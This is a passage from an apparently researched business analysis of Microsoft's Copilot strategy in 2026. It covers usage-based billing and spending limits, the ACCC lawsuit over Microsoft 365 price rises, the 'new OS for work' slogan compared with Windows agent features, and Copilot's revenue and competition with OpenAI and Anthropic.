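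### On by default from 2 November

In June, an administrator had to turn on usage-based billing before anyone could use Cowork. Millward reported that, for Copilot Business customers, usage-based billing would be on by default for eligible services from 2 November 2026.

The change doesn't add a fixed charge, and a firm whose staff use only Chat should pay the same as before. But if a firm hasn't reviewed the new setting, an employee who accepts Chat's suggestion to move a job to Cowork may now spend credits before anyone has set a budget.

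### Limits and off switches

Administrators control this spending on the Cost Management page of the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains how to set up a spending policy there. The policy determines who can use credits, on which services, and how many they can spend each month. A policy can also have no monthly limit, so it's important to check whether the firm's policy sets one.

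When people reach a limit, they lose access to the services that use credits until the first of the next month. Administrators can set a separate limit for each user, so that one person doesn't spend the whole budget, and get an email when someone reaches 70% of their limit. Employees can request more credits and, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork*, pause or cancel a Cowork task that is costing too much.

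By default, a spending policy covers new services as Microsoft adds them, so staff at a firm that approved Cowork in the summer could spend credits on Code this winter. An administrator can turn this setting off, and can block Cowork or any other listed service by unticking it. Office in Copilot should remain available if Cowork is blocked, since editing a document doesn't use credits.

Microsoft's one-year Pre-Purchase Plan gives companies a discount of 5% to 20% on credits bought in advance. Once a company has used up those credits, Microsoft charges for further use at the normal rate, so prepaying doesn't necessarily cap the bill. Any credits left at the end of the year expire.

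Another kind of prepaid credit, the capacity pack, can cap usage. In an April notice about Copilot Chat, Microsoft told administrators they could use these packs without pay-as-you-go billing, which would limit usage to what they had bought. However, Licensing School noticed in July that Microsoft was gradually removing the packs from its Dynamics 365 licensing guide, so it may soon stop selling them.

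### A monthly bill for 50 people

Microsoft suggests estimating the cost of Cowork by multiplying the number of users by the number of tasks and the price of each task. Here is that calculation for an invented firm where all 50 employees have a Copilot seat at $30. It assumes that a light task uses 200 credits, a medium task 550 and a project like Althoff's 10,000, that each credit costs one cent, and that a month has four working weeks.

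In the light month, ten employees use Cowork, each for eight light tasks and two medium ones. In the heavy month, all 50 use it, each for 20 light tasks and ten medium ones, and ten of them also complete one large project every week.

| Cost | Light month | Heavy month |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot seats | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Light tasks | 80 tasks, $160 | 1,000 tasks, $2,000 |
| Medium tasks | 20 tasks, $110 | 500 tasks, $2,750 |
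| Large projects | None | 40 projects, $4,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,770** | **$10,250** |
| Per employee | $35.40 | $205 |

The totals leave out tax, the underlying Microsoft 365 subscription, and any separate use of Code or Autopilot. A firm that pays a different price for Copilot Business can replace the $30 with that price.

Large projects add the most to the cost. If five of the 50 employees each did one a week and nobody else used Cowork, the credits would cost $2,000 a month, more than all the seats. Shelton reaches the same conclusion for an organisation with 6,000 seats. If one in ten employees did one such project a week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the seats.

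Prepaying would save the light-use firm only $150 a year. It would use about 324,000 credits a year, so it could buy the smallest plan, which offers 300,000 credits at a 5% discount.

A limit for each employee does much more to control spending. At 3,000 credits a month each, the firm could spend at most $1,500 on credits and $3,000 in total. But in the heavy month, employees with no large projects would still need 9,500 credits each, so they would run out about a third of the way through.

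Some customers already use up what their licences include. Chris Regan, managing partner of a New Jersey company that sells and sets up Microsoft products, told CRN that most of his customers still stay within their quota, but some reach it a week into the month and keep asking for more. They include people he would never have expected to use AI agents.

### Complaints about cost and licensing

In late September, Office Watch complained that Microsoft hadn't published how many credits a typical Code project or a day of Autopilot would use. Microsoft's October credits guide partly addresses this with a section on Code. Microsoft also offers calculators for estimating costs, but they don't guarantee the final cost.

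Mustafa Suleyman told the Ignite audience that technology and finance chiefs at large customers keep saying their spending on AI is "going through the roof". He offered cheaper Microsoft models as the answer. Shelton replies that a lower price per unit won't help much if companies use far more units.

The rules on licences have also changed quickly. In September 2025, Maginative's *Copilot Now Built Into Microsoft 365 Apps* included the headline "No Extra License Needed". When Microsoft (2026) announced the April withdrawal, it said the change was "to ensure a high-quality experience". That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't help companies that had trained their staff to use the pane.

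Other customers object to having Copilot at all. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Chat Arrives in Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025) found some truth in the fear that Microsoft was "stuffing Copilot into as many places as it can," but considered adding Chat to Word a natural step. For home subscribers, the objection is also about money, because Microsoft raised their plan prices when it added Copilot.

### The Australian case

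Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over that price rise in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the case affects about 2.7 million customers with Personal and Family plans that renewed automatically. Neilson (2025), in *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*, reports that the annual price of Personal rose 46%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of Family rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179.

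The ACCC alleges that from 31 October 2024 Microsoft presented subscribers with only two choices, to accept Copilot at the higher price or to cancel. They could also have moved to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they would see this offer only after they had started to cancel. The ACCC does not dispute Microsoft's right to raise its prices.

Microsoft first responded that consumer trust and transparency were "top priorities" and that it was reviewing the claim. It has since filed a defence, which the Australian law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) analyses. Microsoft accepts that its two emails and its blog post didn't mention Classic. It argues that:

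- subscribers to software should expect it to keep changing, and Copilot was part of that;
- Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who were leaving, and would get no further AI updates;
- the emails told people how to manage or cancel their subscriptions;
- a blog post and a support article explained the Classic option in January 2025;
- its Australian company is only a reseller and wasn't responsible for the messages.

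Maddocks expects Microsoft's main arguments to be hard to sustain in court. The January 2025 explanation looks like a weak defence because it came about 11 weeks after the ACCC says the misleading messages began. The argument about subscriptions explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why the emails left out the cheaper plan. Microsoft's point that Classic was a lesser, temporary product is stronger, though Maddocks thinks it may affect the remedy more than the verdict.

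The ACCC wants penalties against Microsoft and compensation for customers. JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025) reports that the law allows several ways of setting the maximum penalty, including A$50 million and three times the benefit the company gained.

The Federal Court had not ruled on the ACCC's case when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026), published on 25 November, covers a separate case, in which the court rejected one man's claim about three emails from Microsoft.

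European regulators are looking at the same kind of price rise. Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026) reported that Italy's competition authority had opened an investigation by late June. A month later, Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) described a British investigation that also covers whether Microsoft obscured the cheaper Classic plan.

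## What "the new OS for work" means and how far it holds

The price disputes are about Copilot as an extra that Microsoft added to an Office subscription, but Nadella makes a much larger claim for it. According to Constantin, Nadella described it on X on 25 September as "a new OS for work" that Microsoft was building to cover "every model, every form factor, and every task". At Ignite on 17 November, he called it "the new operating system for work". A photograph in Kelly's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* (2026) shows "new OS for work" on the screen behind him.

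The September version is easier to check because it makes specific promises. "Every model" goes too far, since users can only pick models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A form factor is a kind of device, and Copilot runs on both laptops and phones, though Microsoft removed document editing from the phone app last winter. "Every task" is too broad to test. Nadella wrote "we're building", so the September statement works better as an aim than as a description.

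### The "frontier ecosystem"

In the keynote, Nadella linked Copilot to a larger plan. He began with Microsoft's mission of helping every person and organisation achieve more, and said that today this comes down to "how do we collectively build out that frontier ecosystem?"

In AI, "frontier" usually means the most advanced models, and Microsoft also uses it for its early-access programme. The industry uses "ecosystem" for the companies that build on a product or sell things that work with it. Nadella seems to mean an arrangement in which many companies supply models and software, and customers supply their data and knowledge, to produce useful work. Kelly describes Copilot and people as its centre. In a post on X quoted in IANS's *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI tools, Copilot Workspaces at Ignite conference* (2026), Nadella said the aim was to turn technological advances into "real outcomes".

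Hinchcliffe's analysis quotes a more precise line from the keynote, where Nadella said companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company could then buy models from anyone and still decide what those models may read and do. An operating system treats programs in much the same way. Windows, for example, lets the user decide whether another company's video-calling program can use the microphone.

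### What an operating system does

The account manager who looks after Harbour Foods relies on Windows all day, mostly without noticing. The table lists what Windows does and the nearest equivalent in Copilot.

| Job of an operating system | On a Windows laptop | Nearest thing in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start programs and give them a common interface | Opens Excel in a window that moves and closes like any other | Home's single box, with Office beside the conversation |
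| Share out scarce resources | Divides the processor and memory between Excel, a browser and a video call | Auto, and the limits on credits |
| Keep and find files | Records where each file is on the drive | Library and Work IQ |
| Enforce identities and permissions | Refuses to open another user's private folder | Work accounts, file permissions and Agent 365 |
| Let outside developers build on it | Gives programmers standard ways to draw a window or save a file | Plugins, connectors and Copilot Managed Runtime |

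### Starting programs

Copilot does part of this job better than Windows, where the manager has to know which program suits the task. In Copilot, they describe the result and the right editor opens. Spataro writes that "you were the glue holding it all together" when asking questions, handing off work and building things happened in different tools.

However, Windows can start almost any program written for it, including a rival's browser and a 15-year-old stock-control system. Copilot opens its own tools, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and products that someone has connected to it. If the warehouse uses delivery software with no plugin, the manager usually has to go back to the desktop.

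Plain language is also a less predictable interface than buttons, because the same request to Copilot can produce two different memos.

### Sharing out models and computing power

Windows switches the processor between programs many times a second, so a long calculation in Excel shouldn't freeze a video call. Auto is a little like this because it gives a strong model to one request and a cheaper one to another. But Auto only decides how much computation to use for each request. Microsoft still has to divide the machines in its data centres among millions of users.

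Agents will make that harder. Charles Lamanna, one of the executives in charge of Microsoft 365 and Copilot's platform, told GeekWire to expect "a massive surge of demand" on the servers behind Microsoft 365, because agents are "nonstop". An Autopilot can check email all night, and a company may have hundreds of them. Keeping them from slowing down everyone else's email is a classic operating-system problem, and Microsoft will have to solve most of it in the systems underneath Copilot.

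Credit limits are a closer match for the individual company. A limit on each employee stops one person from using up the shared pool, much as an operating system can stop one program from taking all the memory. Unlike memory, though, credits cost money to use, and an employee who reaches the limit has to wait until the first of the next month for more.

### Keeping and finding files

Copilot doesn't have its own file system for Office documents. OneDrive and SharePoint store them, and the files would still be there if the company cancelled Copilot.

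Windows traditionally searches for files by name, folder and words. Work IQ also uses the connections between files, people and meetings, and an ordinary operating system has very little information about those.

A Windows folder with 60 files in it lists all 60, but Work IQ leaves most things out. That makes it useful, but it also means the manager can't treat its answer as a complete list. Anyone who has to hand over every document about Harbour Foods, perhaps for a lawsuit, needs a proper search.

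### Identities and permissions

When a program requests a file, Windows checks the user's account before allowing or refusing access. AI needs the same kind of outside control. At Ignite, Nadella said that "by definition, you can't" trust such powerful technology.

Copilot works under strict controls, but other Microsoft services supply most of them. Entra manages the accounts, SharePoint and OneDrive hold the file permissions, and Agent 365 keeps the policies for agents. All of these would still work without Copilot. In this respect, Copilot is more like a program that follows an operating system's rules than an operating system itself.

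Outside Microsoft 365, Copilot has even less authority. Hinchcliffe points to a demonstration where a Teams conversation and an Outlook thread appear next to a live sales opportunity in Salesforce, and Copilot, with permission, changes the Salesforce record. Salesforce decides what the user may do to the record, while Microsoft controls access to the conversation and the emails. If the change is wrong, the customer's technology chief will need evidence from both Microsoft and Salesforce. Copilot can't override Salesforce the way Windows can override the programs running on a laptop, and few Salesforce customers would want it to.

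### Outside developers

The operating-system comparison probably works best for developers. Microsoft made Work IQ's programming interfaces generally available to them in June 2026, according to *Microsoft 365 Is Becoming an AI Operating System*, a post by the technology consultancy CGNET. A developer can therefore rely on Microsoft to find the right emails, just as the developer of a Windows program relies on Windows to save a file. Other companies are also building on Copilot. Millward reports that the preview of Salesforce in Copilot includes more than 38 ready-made sales skills.

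But developers have less freedom with Copilot than on Windows. Traditionally, anyone could write a Windows program at home and give it to a friend without asking Microsoft. At work, a Copilot plugin is subject to the IT department's rules, and an outside agent's calls to Work IQ can cost credits.

Copilot may also resemble an operating system in being hard to leave. Windows customers have had this problem for decades, since a program written for Windows doesn't normally run on a Mac. Hinchcliffe points out that a connector only lets another agent reach a service. To move to a competitor, a company would need to take its skills, tests, policy decisions and records of past actions with it, and they would have to work in the competitor's product. He recommends testing this before believing any promise about it.

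### Copilot controls no hardware

The most serious objection to the "new OS for work" pitch is that Copilot runs on Windows, macOS and phones and in web browsers, but doesn't control any of the machines.

When the manager presses the laptop's power button, Windows loads first. It gets the drive, screen and keyboard working, connects to the network and signs the manager in. Copilot can open only after that, and it needs Windows to give it space on the screen and pass on whatever the manager types. The manager could delete Copilot and the laptop would still work. The servers that run Copilot's AI models also need operating systems.

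In the ordinary sense, then, Copilot is an application. Microsoft could accept this and still defend the slogan by pointing to the words "for work", taking the phrase to mean the place where people start their work and where software coordinates it. Kelly says the ambition is to make Copilot the "foundational layer" for knowledge work. Dolejš's Czech trade press article, *Microsoft chce z Copilota udělat „nový operační systém pro práci“*, similarly describes a central working environment where people talk to AI, give it tasks and edit documents.

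The reply is somewhat convincing, because the device matters less than it used to. If the manager swaps the Windows laptop for a Mac, the same files, projects and conversations will be available in Copilot, which neither laptop's operating system can provide on its own.

But this describes only the shell, the part of an operating system that users see and use to start everything else. In Windows, the shell includes the Start menu, taskbar and desktop. Microsoft is trying to make Copilot a shell for office work that looks the same on every device, with some developer tools attached, so "the new shell for work" would be a more accurate description.

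Even as a shell, Copilot has to persuade people to use it, because they can open Word directly, whereas Windows users can't avoid seeing the desktop. Yeung notes that fewer than 7% of Microsoft's commercial seats, or under 32 million, have paid Copilot. Most office workers therefore don't start their work in the full version today.

### The other operating system, in October

On 7 October, twelve days after Nadella's post on X, Microsoft held an event in San Francisco about Windows, its actual operating system. "We're building the OS for hybrid intelligence," said Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows and devices. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* that Davuluri wants Windows to go beyond running applications for people and let agents work independently for hours.

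"Hybrid intelligence" means running some AI on the PC and some in the cloud. In *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a post from its Windows blog that a user forum copied, Microsoft says it is making the change because agents "raise the bar for compute, security, and control".

The most important security feature is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which is generally available on Windows 11. An organisation sets a policy for which files and networks an agent may use, and Windows blocks the agent when it tries to use any others. Davuluri argues that existing sandboxes aren't good enough for agents, because the limits need to change with every request and every tool the agent uses. Microsoft is also giving agents identities and permissions separate from the user's.

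A second feature, HydraFusion, decides where the work runs. Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) describes it as a task-routing system from GitHub that Microsoft planned to release in an experimental preview that month. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, joined Nadella on stage and said of MXC, "Without it, nonstarter." Huang was not a neutral judge, since Nvidia makes the chips in the new PCs that Microsoft was launching.

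Windows is therefore getting agent features that match several rows of the table much more literally than Copilot's do. Because Windows controls the machine, it can stop an agent from opening a file.

### Whether the two claims compete

They mostly describe different layers. Suppose the manager asks Copilot to compare a contract on the laptop with the latest emails from Harbour Foods. Copilot could take the request, find the emails through Work IQ and write the comparison. Windows could give the agent access to the contracts folder, block it from the family photos and run a simple part of the job on the laptop's own chip. Some of this is still in preview or not yet released, but the division of work makes sense.

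Microsoft is also joining the layers together. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) describes a plan for Copilot to collect the files a user needs for a tax return from across the laptop, without using the cloud. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, called it "built natively for Windows". *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence* (Quickenden, 2026) describes Copilot as becoming part of the operating system rather than just another application.

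Home and Windows Search overlap as places to start a task. Quickenden notes that Windows Search is also growing from a search box into something that can take actions. An employee may soon be able to type the same request into either one, and will reasonably wonder which to use.

Davuluri's promise of "unmetered intelligence" on the PC is also in some tension with Microsoft's usage-based pricing for Cowork and Autopilot. If a laptop can do a job well enough on its own, a finance department will probably prefer that.

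Someone who leaves Windows also loses one of the layers. On a Mac, the manager can still open Copilot but doesn't have Windows to contain the agents. Even on a Windows laptop, the containers don't help much with an Autopilot, because it runs on a computer in the cloud.

### Earlier operating-system slogans

Customers had reacted badly to similar words from Davuluri in November 2025, when he described Windows in a post as becoming an "agentic OS." Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, interviewed him about the backlash and his commitment to making Windows better and more reliable. Herrera adds that many users had complained about Copilot constantly appearing in Windows. Nadella's slogan may have been received better because it was about an app that people can ignore.

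Microsoft has also experimented with a more literal version of the idea. TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents* compares Nadella's claim with Project Aion, a leaked plan for a separate operating system built around Copilot. Users would have chatted with Copilot to run apps and make documents inside a version of the Edge browser. Microsoft appears to have shelved the project, but TechSpot found that parts of it closely resembled the video of the new Copilot.

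It is less clear whether Nadella ever made the same claim for Teams. The comparison would have been natural, since Teams also opens other companies' apps inside its own window. Davuluri's precedent is better documented, but it was about Windows, which is an actual operating system.

### Who accepts the phrase

Yeung uses the term readily. On the eve of the keynote, he wrote that Microsoft was "pushing to make Copilot the work operating system" and described a layer that would tie Windows, Microsoft 365 and other tools together. CGNET's title went further, but applied the term to Microsoft 365 as a whole. That is arguably a better fit, because Microsoft 365 includes the storage, accounts and permissions that Copilot uses.

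TechSpot is the most sceptical. It puts "OS" in quotation marks and questions whether the new Copilot tools will join a "growing trail of shelved AI initiatives". Its examples are Recall, a Windows feature that saves screenshots, and the Copilot+ PC brand, which it says Microsoft has abandoned. Millward was still reporting on new Copilot+ PCs less than two weeks later, which weakens the second example. TechSpot's doubt is also about whether Microsoft will stick with the idea, not whether the name is accurate.

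Hinchcliffe takes the ambition seriously but limits it. In his account, Copilot can become the place where people interact with their software, while the business applications underneath keep the records and enforce their own rules. That would be an important position for Microsoft, though well short of an operating system.

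## Why Microsoft is putting Copilot ahead of Office

Microsoft would benefit greatly if people started their office work in Copilot. So many companies already pay for Office that new customers are hard to find. Paid business seats for Microsoft 365 grew just 5% in the year to September. Copilot gives Microsoft something more to sell to existing customers.

On an earnings call in July, an analyst asked Nadella where Copilot's income would mainly come from (Microsoft, 2026). Nadella said Office was much narrower by comparison, because Copilot is a tool for a whole enterprise and earns money both per seat and by use. Journalists and analysts add reasons that Microsoft talks about less, such as nervous investors and competition from OpenAI and Anthropic.

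### How many people have a paid seat

Microsoft first published a figure for paid Copilot seats in January, when it reported 15 million. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that this excluded home subscribers and employees who use Copilot Chat without a Copilot licence. The figure rose to 20 million in April and over 30 million in July.

| Results published | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
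|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| July 2026 | 30 million | About 464 million | 6.5% |
| October 2026 | No new figure | About 470 million | 6.4%, using July's Copilot figure |

The July total is an estimate, and the October one probably is too. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) gets the July figure of 464 million by adding half a year's growth to the January total. The October figure of 470 million, from Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026), looks about right. Microsoft had reported 446 million seats a year earlier (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*, 2026), and 5% more than that is 468 million.

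In October, an analyst asked whether Microsoft had disclosed a new Copilot number. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said it had not, and that the company had talked about "momentum in revenue and usage", according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The true share in October was probably above 6.4%, since the Copilot count is three months older than the total.

Growth may well have slowed after July, which could explain the missing number, but some slowdown would be normal. The July figure covered the end of Microsoft's financial year, when large customers often sign to get a discount, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out. It offers two readings of the 6.5%: Copilot has plenty of room to grow, or Microsoft has persuaded fewer than one in 15 after three years of heavy promotion. Both are fair, though the number of seats doubled in six months, so the second may soon be out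 of date.

### What a seat shows about use

A paid seat shows that an employer bought a licence, but not how much the employee uses it. Some employers also buy many seats at once. EY gave 400,000 employees the E7 bundle, which includes Copilot, and NHS England is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff. If the July count includes all of those seats, the two buyers account for about 3% of it.

Most of the usage figures Microsoft publishes are growth rates. Nadella said in October that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but without a starting number, nobody outside the company can calculate how many people that is. In July, Microsoft defined "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, and said that customers now reach that level within days of deployment instead of months. Someone who opens Copilot once a month could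 count as active by that measure.

Putting Word into Copilot could help Microsoft commercially. An employee who edits documents in the app has a reason to open it every day, and an employer is more likely to renew a licence that people use. Microsoft hasn't described it this way, but someone there has probably thought of it.

### What the seats bring in

At the list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because large customers rarely pay the list price. Microsoft's revenue in its last financial year was $331 billion, so Copilot seats account for about 3% at most.

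Selling Copilot for the other 440 million seats at the same price would add $158 billion in annual revenue. Microsoft won't sell it for all of them, because much of the recent growth in Microsoft 365 seats has come from small firms and frontline workers, such as shop staff, and many of them would get little from a $30 assistant. But even a tenth of those 440 million seats would add almost $16 billion a year.

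Investors want Copilot to bring in money soon. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, writes that they have been anxious about Copilot since its slow start and want proof that Microsoft's AI bets earn solid revenue. The company spent $45.2 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the September quarter alone. It is a little unfair to weigh that spending against Copilot alone, because most of the machines also serve Azure, where revenue grew 48%. With Azure doing so well, Copilot could disappoint investors for some time without putting Microsoft in financial trouble.

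Selling more to existing customers seems to be working. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, revenue from Microsoft 365's commercial cloud services rose 17%. Seats grew 5%, so revenue per seat rose about 11%. Hood attributed most of this to premium licences, including Copilot. However, the revenue figure now also includes GitHub Copilot, which Hood said was the reason results beat expectations. The 11% therefore overstates how much more Microsoft earns from each Office user.

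### Charging for work

Charging a fixed price per seat makes Copilot's heaviest users the least profitable for Microsoft, because every request uses expensive computing power. With Word, someone who uses it all day costs Microsoft hardly more than someone who opens it twice a week.

In July, Hood said that heavier use of Copilot had slightly lowered the profit margin of the division that includes Office. GitHub Copilot's growing use also reduced margins, which improved after GitHub began charging by usage in June.

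Nadella describes the change more cheerfully. He says the IT department pays for seats so that everyone has a capable assistant, and other departments pay for agents from their own budgets when the work is worth it. Spataro goes further and tells customers that spending on usage "belongs to the business the way headcount does". This is a clever comparison for a seller, because a $100 Cowork project looks expensive next to a $30 seat but cheap next to several days of an employee's salary.

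The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the September quarter, but from a small base, since Cowork had only begun charging in July. GitHub is an encouraging precedent, because its Copilot revenue growth sped up sharply in the quarter when usage charges began, and use of credits for its agents has since more than doubled. But programmers were already used to paying this way, and Nadella and Hood expect office workers to take longer.

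Customers may also resist. Large customers already complain about their AI bills, and Microsoft has given smaller ones more time and protection. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that usage-based billing for Copilot Business now starts by default on 1 December instead of 2 November. The default limit is 4,000 credits, or $40, per user each month, and resellers can set it to zero. A sensible limit makes it easier for a small firm to agree, but it also caps what Microsoft can earn.

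### Fewer employees, fewer seats

If agents do more of the work, companies may employ fewer people, and Microsoft sells most of its office software by the person.

A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees pays $40 a month per person for Microsoft 365 and another $30 for Copilot. If it lets 100 people go because agents now do their work, Microsoft loses $7,000 a month. To make up for that, the remaining 900 employees would have to spend about $7.80 each on credits every month, roughly the price of one heavy Cowork task. That seems achievable, but it may not replace the lost profit, because Microsoft has to pay to run the agents, while a rarely used seat costs it very little.

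Usage charges help protect Microsoft's revenue if its customers cut staff. Microsoft earns from both seats and credits while companies keep their employees, and it still earns from usage if they replace employees with agents, provided those are Microsoft agents and not Claude or ChatGPT.

Paid seats are still growing, though growth slipped from 6% to 5% between the July and October results. Hood blamed this partly on weaker sales work, not on agents. In October, Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce, while its move into AI put pressure on costs. The offer doesn't show that agents replaced anyone at Microsoft, but if many of its customers made similar offers, its seat count would fall.

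### When another assistant makes the file

People no longer need to open Word to make a proper Word document, as they more or less did for decades. Anthropic's Claude can create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from a chat, and OpenAI's ChatGPT can make spreadsheets and slides. Google has put its Gemini assistant into its competing programs, Docs, Sheets and Slides, which can export Office files. Herrera reported in August that Microsoft wanted the new Copilot app to compete better with Anthropic and OpenAI, and described those two companies as the market leaders.

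Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna has given perhaps the best account of the danger, although he was talking about other companies' software. He predicts that most business software will end up running behind AI agents and lose pricing power and customer loyalty (Bishop, 2026, *‘Agents are very harsh customers’*). People get attached to a program they know, but an agent can use whichever one is cheapest or easiest.

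Suppose the Harbour Foods account manager asks ChatGPT for the quarterly review. ChatGPT produces a Word file, colleagues open it in Word, and the company still pays for Microsoft 365, so at first Microsoft loses nothing. But the manager is now working in ChatGPT and will probably ask it for the follow-up email and the slides as well, and OpenAI can charge for any long task. When the Copilot licence comes up for renewal, the manager's boss may ask why the company should pay $30 for it.

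Where people start their work therefore matters more than the file, because whoever owns that starting point chooses the default model, suggests the next tool and decides when to charge for a request.

One weakness in the plan is that people who start their work in Copilot may find it easy to switch to another assistant. Office kept its customers partly because colleagues, macros and old files tied them to it, but people can try another assistant by opening a browser tab. Copilot needs similar ties, which shared workspaces, saved memory and apps built with Code could provide.

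Companies that own useful services can also refuse to let another company's agent use them. When Lamanna spoke, Amazon was blocking Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site. Microsoft, by contrast, offers a Work IQ plugin for ChatGPT, so it can still try to earn money from the underlying data if employees insist on starting their work in ChatGPT.

### Free copies of Office

AI is also making the editor itself easier to copy. This autumn, AI-written clones of Office appeared that mostly work. Office Watch's *Free Microsoft Office Clones* (2026) tested WordCraft, GridCraft and DeckCraft, free programs that imitate Word, Excel and PowerPoint down to the menus and keyboard shortcuts. They open and save Office files and run on Windows, Mac and Linux.

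| Clone | What it covers | Developers' estimate of readiness for real work |
|---|---|---|
| WordCraft | Tracked changes, comments, mail merge, footnotes | About 60% |
| GridCraft | 501 of Excel's 523 worksheet functions | About 50% |
| DeckCraft | 79% of PowerPoint's features, 93% of the core ones | None given; at an earlier stage |

GridCraft has 96% of Excel's functions, but its developers consider it only half ready because it struggles with very large workbooks and with keeping real Excel files intact. Copying a function is a well-defined job for a programmer or an AI. Finance departments, though, have workbooks that several people have patched for years, and handling those is much harder.

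Office Watch was still fairly impressed. It could open and edit its own files without trouble, apart from some Excel functions. That may already be enough for a student or a club treasurer, but a company would want support, security updates and some confidence that a contract will look the same on the other party's screen.

If the clones improve as fast as AI coding tools have, software that can edit Word files could become almost free within a few years. Microsoft would then be wise to earn its money from something a clone can't provide. This is the best commercial argument for putting Copilot ahead of Office, but it is an inference, since Microsoft has not said that the clones influenced its plans.

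### Formats and company data

For now, Microsoft benefits from the Office formats even when a competitor's product makes the file. When Claude writes a Word document, the recipient has another reason to have Word, since they will want to open, check and correct the document in the program that handles the format best.

Company data is probably the stronger advantage. Nadella told investors in October that the knowledge underneath Microsoft 365 is one of the most important databases any company has. A clone can open last quarter's review, but it doesn't have the email that changed the delivery date or the record of who may see the price list. Nearly 60,000 customers now use the Microsoft IQ services that supply AI with this kind of context, up 25% in a quarter.

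But customers own the data and can give other assistants access to it. Microsoft's own ChatGPT plugin makes that easier. Microsoft's advantage would then depend on whether Copilot uses the data better, or costs less, than a competitor connected to the same mailbox.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, suppliers and rivals

Microsoft depends on the two companies it most needs to beat.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
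|---|---|---|
| Supplies models for Copilot | Yes | Yes |
| Buys computing from Microsoft | Yes | At least $44.9 billion from November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Microsoft owns a stake | Yes | Yes; it gained $3.2 billion in the June quarter |
| Competes with Copilot | ChatGPT | Claude, including Claude Cowork |

On the October call, Goldman Sachs analyst Gabriela Borges put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, and Nadella didn't dispute it. That is about $10 billion, which all 30 million Copilot seats would take nearly a year to bring in, even at full price. Anthropic's commitment, which Herrera found in its prospectus, averages just under $7 billion a year and applies however much computing Anthropic uses.

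In the short run, Microsoft benefits when its rivals do well. If a company drops Copilot for ChatGPT, some of the money may still reach Microsoft because OpenAI pays it for computing.

Nadella seems unwilling to rely on a few large customers. He told analysts that selling a lot of capacity to four customers is "not a business as far as I'm concerned". A large customer can build its own data centres or move to Amazon, and it will bargain hard. Millions of office workers are less likely to leave all at once.

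The arrangement also causes friction over computing power. Microsoft has more demand than it can serve, so a chip that answers Copilot requests isn't available to a paying Azure customer. Herrera reported in August that Microsoft had been diverting computing resources towards improving Copilot. Nadella describes a common pool that goes wherever it is worth most. This is sensible, but it means Microsoft has to keep justifying Copilot's share when customers as eager as OpenAI want the same capacity.

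### Swapping the models

Copilot sits above the AI models, which gives Microsoft some protection from the companies that supply them. In July, Nadella told investors that "every model is substitutable". *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) describes Microsoft's pitch as offering the best layer between customers and any company's models, while customers keep control of their own knowledge.

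Nadella said in October that 90% of Copilot queries use Auto, which lets Microsoft choose the model that handles each request. Microsoft can therefore move work from an expensive supplier to a cheaper one without asking millions of people to change a setting. Nadella wants OpenAI and Anthropic to compete for every task, instead of once a quarter.

Microsoft is also building its own cheaper models, called MAI. It aims to match the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. It unveiled its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, this summer, and Constantin reports that MAI Code 2 led the new models at Ignite.

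Office already uses some of the MAI models. In July, Nadella said that MAI-Code-1-Flash matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel, at a much lower cost. In PowerPoint, an MAI image model had cut the cost of the specialised chips by up to 84%. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the Excel comparison leaves out difficult tasks. But most office requests are probably for common tasks, so the savings could be large.

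The plan has two problems. Three to six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and the companies with the best models can put them in their own assistants first. The models also aren't as interchangeable as Nadella suggests. Microsoft can easily swap the model that drafts a memo, but Cowork, its most ambitious agent, still requires customers to allow Anthropic's models, and replacing Anthropic there looks much harder.

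### The Teams case and what it could mean for Copilot

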